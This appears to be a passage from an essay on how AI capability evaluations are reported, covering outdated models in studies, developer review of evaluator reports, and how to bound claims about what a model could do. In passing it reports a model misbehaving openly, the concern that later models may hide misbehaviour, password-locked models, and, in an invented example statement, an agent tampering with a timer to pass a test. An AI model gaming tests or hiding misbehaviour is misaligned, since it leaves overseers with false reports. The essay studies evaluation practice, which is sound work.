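Many published studies fall far short of this standard. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. The search found 112,303 records, of which 18,574 qualified as evaluations of such models. For each paper whose model had a score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the study compared the best model tested with the highest-scoring model publicly available at the time.

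The median paper tested a model 10.45 index points behind the frontier. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap is growing by roughly four points a year. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the tests took place, so most of the dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. This may be because the estimated dates are often too late, which would make the models look more outdated than they were, or because researchers who record their dates also tend to choose newer models. Either way, the models were usually behind the frontier, but it is unclear how far.

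The findings on disclosure depend less on dates. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts said whether reasoning was switched on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Someone who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may not learn that the study used a small, cheap model with no tools.

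Several small omissions can add up. In an illustration from the same paper, nine aspects of a setup, such as the tools or the reasoning setting, each retain 90% of the model's ability, so together they retain 39% (0.9⁹). At 95% each, they retain 63%. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the aspects are not independent, since a good choice in one can make up for a poor choice in another.

The audit does not show how many of the papers' conclusions were wrong, because nobody repeated the studies with better models. It proposes a 13-item reporting checklist. Outside evaluators such as METR do not have the same problem with outdated models when they publish. But developers now release new models every few weeks or months, so a reader who cites METR's September result a year later as evidence of what "AI" can do in research will also be generalizing from an outdated model.

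### Who approves the wording?

OpenAI's list of disclosures makes an exception for security and confidentiality concerns, and evaluators' agreements often give the developer a say in what counts as such a concern. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. It noted that, despite informal limits on OpenAI's review, the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

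A developer's review can change the meaning of a report without removing any facts. After the same ten days of tests, an evaluator could truthfully write "we found no evidence that the model can automate AI research" or "we could not rule out that the model can automate AI research". The first sounds much more reassuring. Neither reveals confidential information, so a developer whose review is limited to confidentiality would have no grounds to ask the evaluator to replace one with the other. A developer with a general right to edit could ask for the change without readers knowing.

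METR obtained better terms for a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could not veto the public report, but could redact or anonymise their own non-public information. They saw a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval, and METR made minor edits in response.

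Even so, until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left the study without any public announcement. Under such terms, a reader can't tell whether the findings come from every company that took part or only from those that liked how the study was going. All four companies in this study stayed. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. If evaluators apply that rule only to unflattering claims, the report as a whole will be too favorable, even though the rule is reasonable for any single claim.

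Evaluators can reduce the harm from withholding information by telling readers what is missing. The pilot report begins by stating that, except where noted, the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced a conclusion, and it discloses that METR saw five passages that are missing from the public version of Anthropic's report. Such statements let readers judge how much they are taking on trust, which is especially useful when redactions are extensive, as they were in METR's later assessment at Anthropic. Evaluators could also list every change to their conclusions that a developer requested.

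### Can anyone refute "it may be able to do more"?

A sceptic might object that this approach is unfair to the developer. However low a model scores, an evaluator can say that someone might do better with another scaffold, a bigger budget or some fine-tuning, and no test could rule that out. If the caveat applies equally to a very weak model and a very strong one, it gives no information about either.

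The objection is right about the unlimited claim, but evidence can refute a claim that names the setups and budget it covers. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. If another team then doubles the score in a week, the declaration was wrong. METR recommends checking afterwards by having a second team try to improve the result and by comparing the evaluator's predictions with what the model later does.

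It also helps to report how the score changed with more effort. Suppose one agent solves 20% of tasks with $30 per attempt, 30% with $100 and 40% with $300, while another solves 38%, 40% and 40% at the same budgets. Both reach 40%, but there is much better evidence that the first might do more with a larger budget. A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because the scaffold may be preventing the agent from using the extra money. METR found that its GPT-4o agents made poor use of larger budgets, possibly in part because their simple scaffold cut out the middle of long transcripts.

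A failed search for a better setup is also evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an evaluator initially sees a 30% chance that some permitted setup would at least double the score. If such a setup exists, the evaluator thinks ten days of work would find it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after finding nothing:

chance that such a setup exists = (0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

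The search has halved the evaluator's initial estimate. If a hurried three-day search had only a 10% chance of finding the setup, its failure would lower the estimate only from 30% to 28%. The 60% figure is the weak point of the calculation, since evaluators seldom know how good their searches are. They could estimate it by testing their procedure on password-locked models and by recording how often other people later beat their results by a wide margin.

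Use after release provides further evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR considered the company's evidence inadequate but agreed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, partly because nobody had publicly reported using the model to automate any key area of research since its release. Thousands of users trying different setups search far more broadly than any evaluator can. Their results are a less reliable guide to what the developer can do, because the developer can fine-tune the model and need not publish what it finds.

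Lastly, an evaluator should say in advance what would change its mind. METR did this for the alignment of OpenAI's models. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse problems. If future models misbehave much less, METR said, it could become more concerned, because they may have learned to hide their misbehavior. A critic could object that METR would then worry whether or not a model behaved well. To answer this objection, METR would need to name evidence that would distinguish a well-behaved model from a secretive one. METR concedes that a traditional pre-deployment test cannot provide such evidence, because obtaining it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. This is easier for research ability, since an evaluator can name a score or a piece of work that would change its conclusion.

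### A model statement

An evaluator that had spent ten days on our training-program example might write the following. All the details are invented.

> Testers had API access to the final checkpoint of Model X for ten business days to test whether it could speed up training programs without human help. They tried two scaffolds, with a limit of $500 per attempt and no fine-tuning. With the better scaffold, the agent sped up 7 of 20 programs (35%; 95% confidence interval 15% to 59%, for chance variation only). It tampered with the timer in two other attempts, which counted as failures. Of the other 11 failures, testers judged seven to be real and four to be fixable, but they had no time to rerun those four. If all four had succeeded, the score would have been 55%. With half the budget, the agent sped up five programs, so its performance may still have been rising with more spending. The 35%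 describes this scaffold and budget and is not an upper limit. The tests did not cover choosing research questions or measure how much Model X speeds up the developer's own research. The testers think it unlikely that Model X could carry out a research project alone. They would reconsider if another scaffold or a tenfold budget raised the score above 70%, or if experts accepted its work on an unpublished question. The developer reviewed this statement for confidential information and requested no changes to its conclusions.
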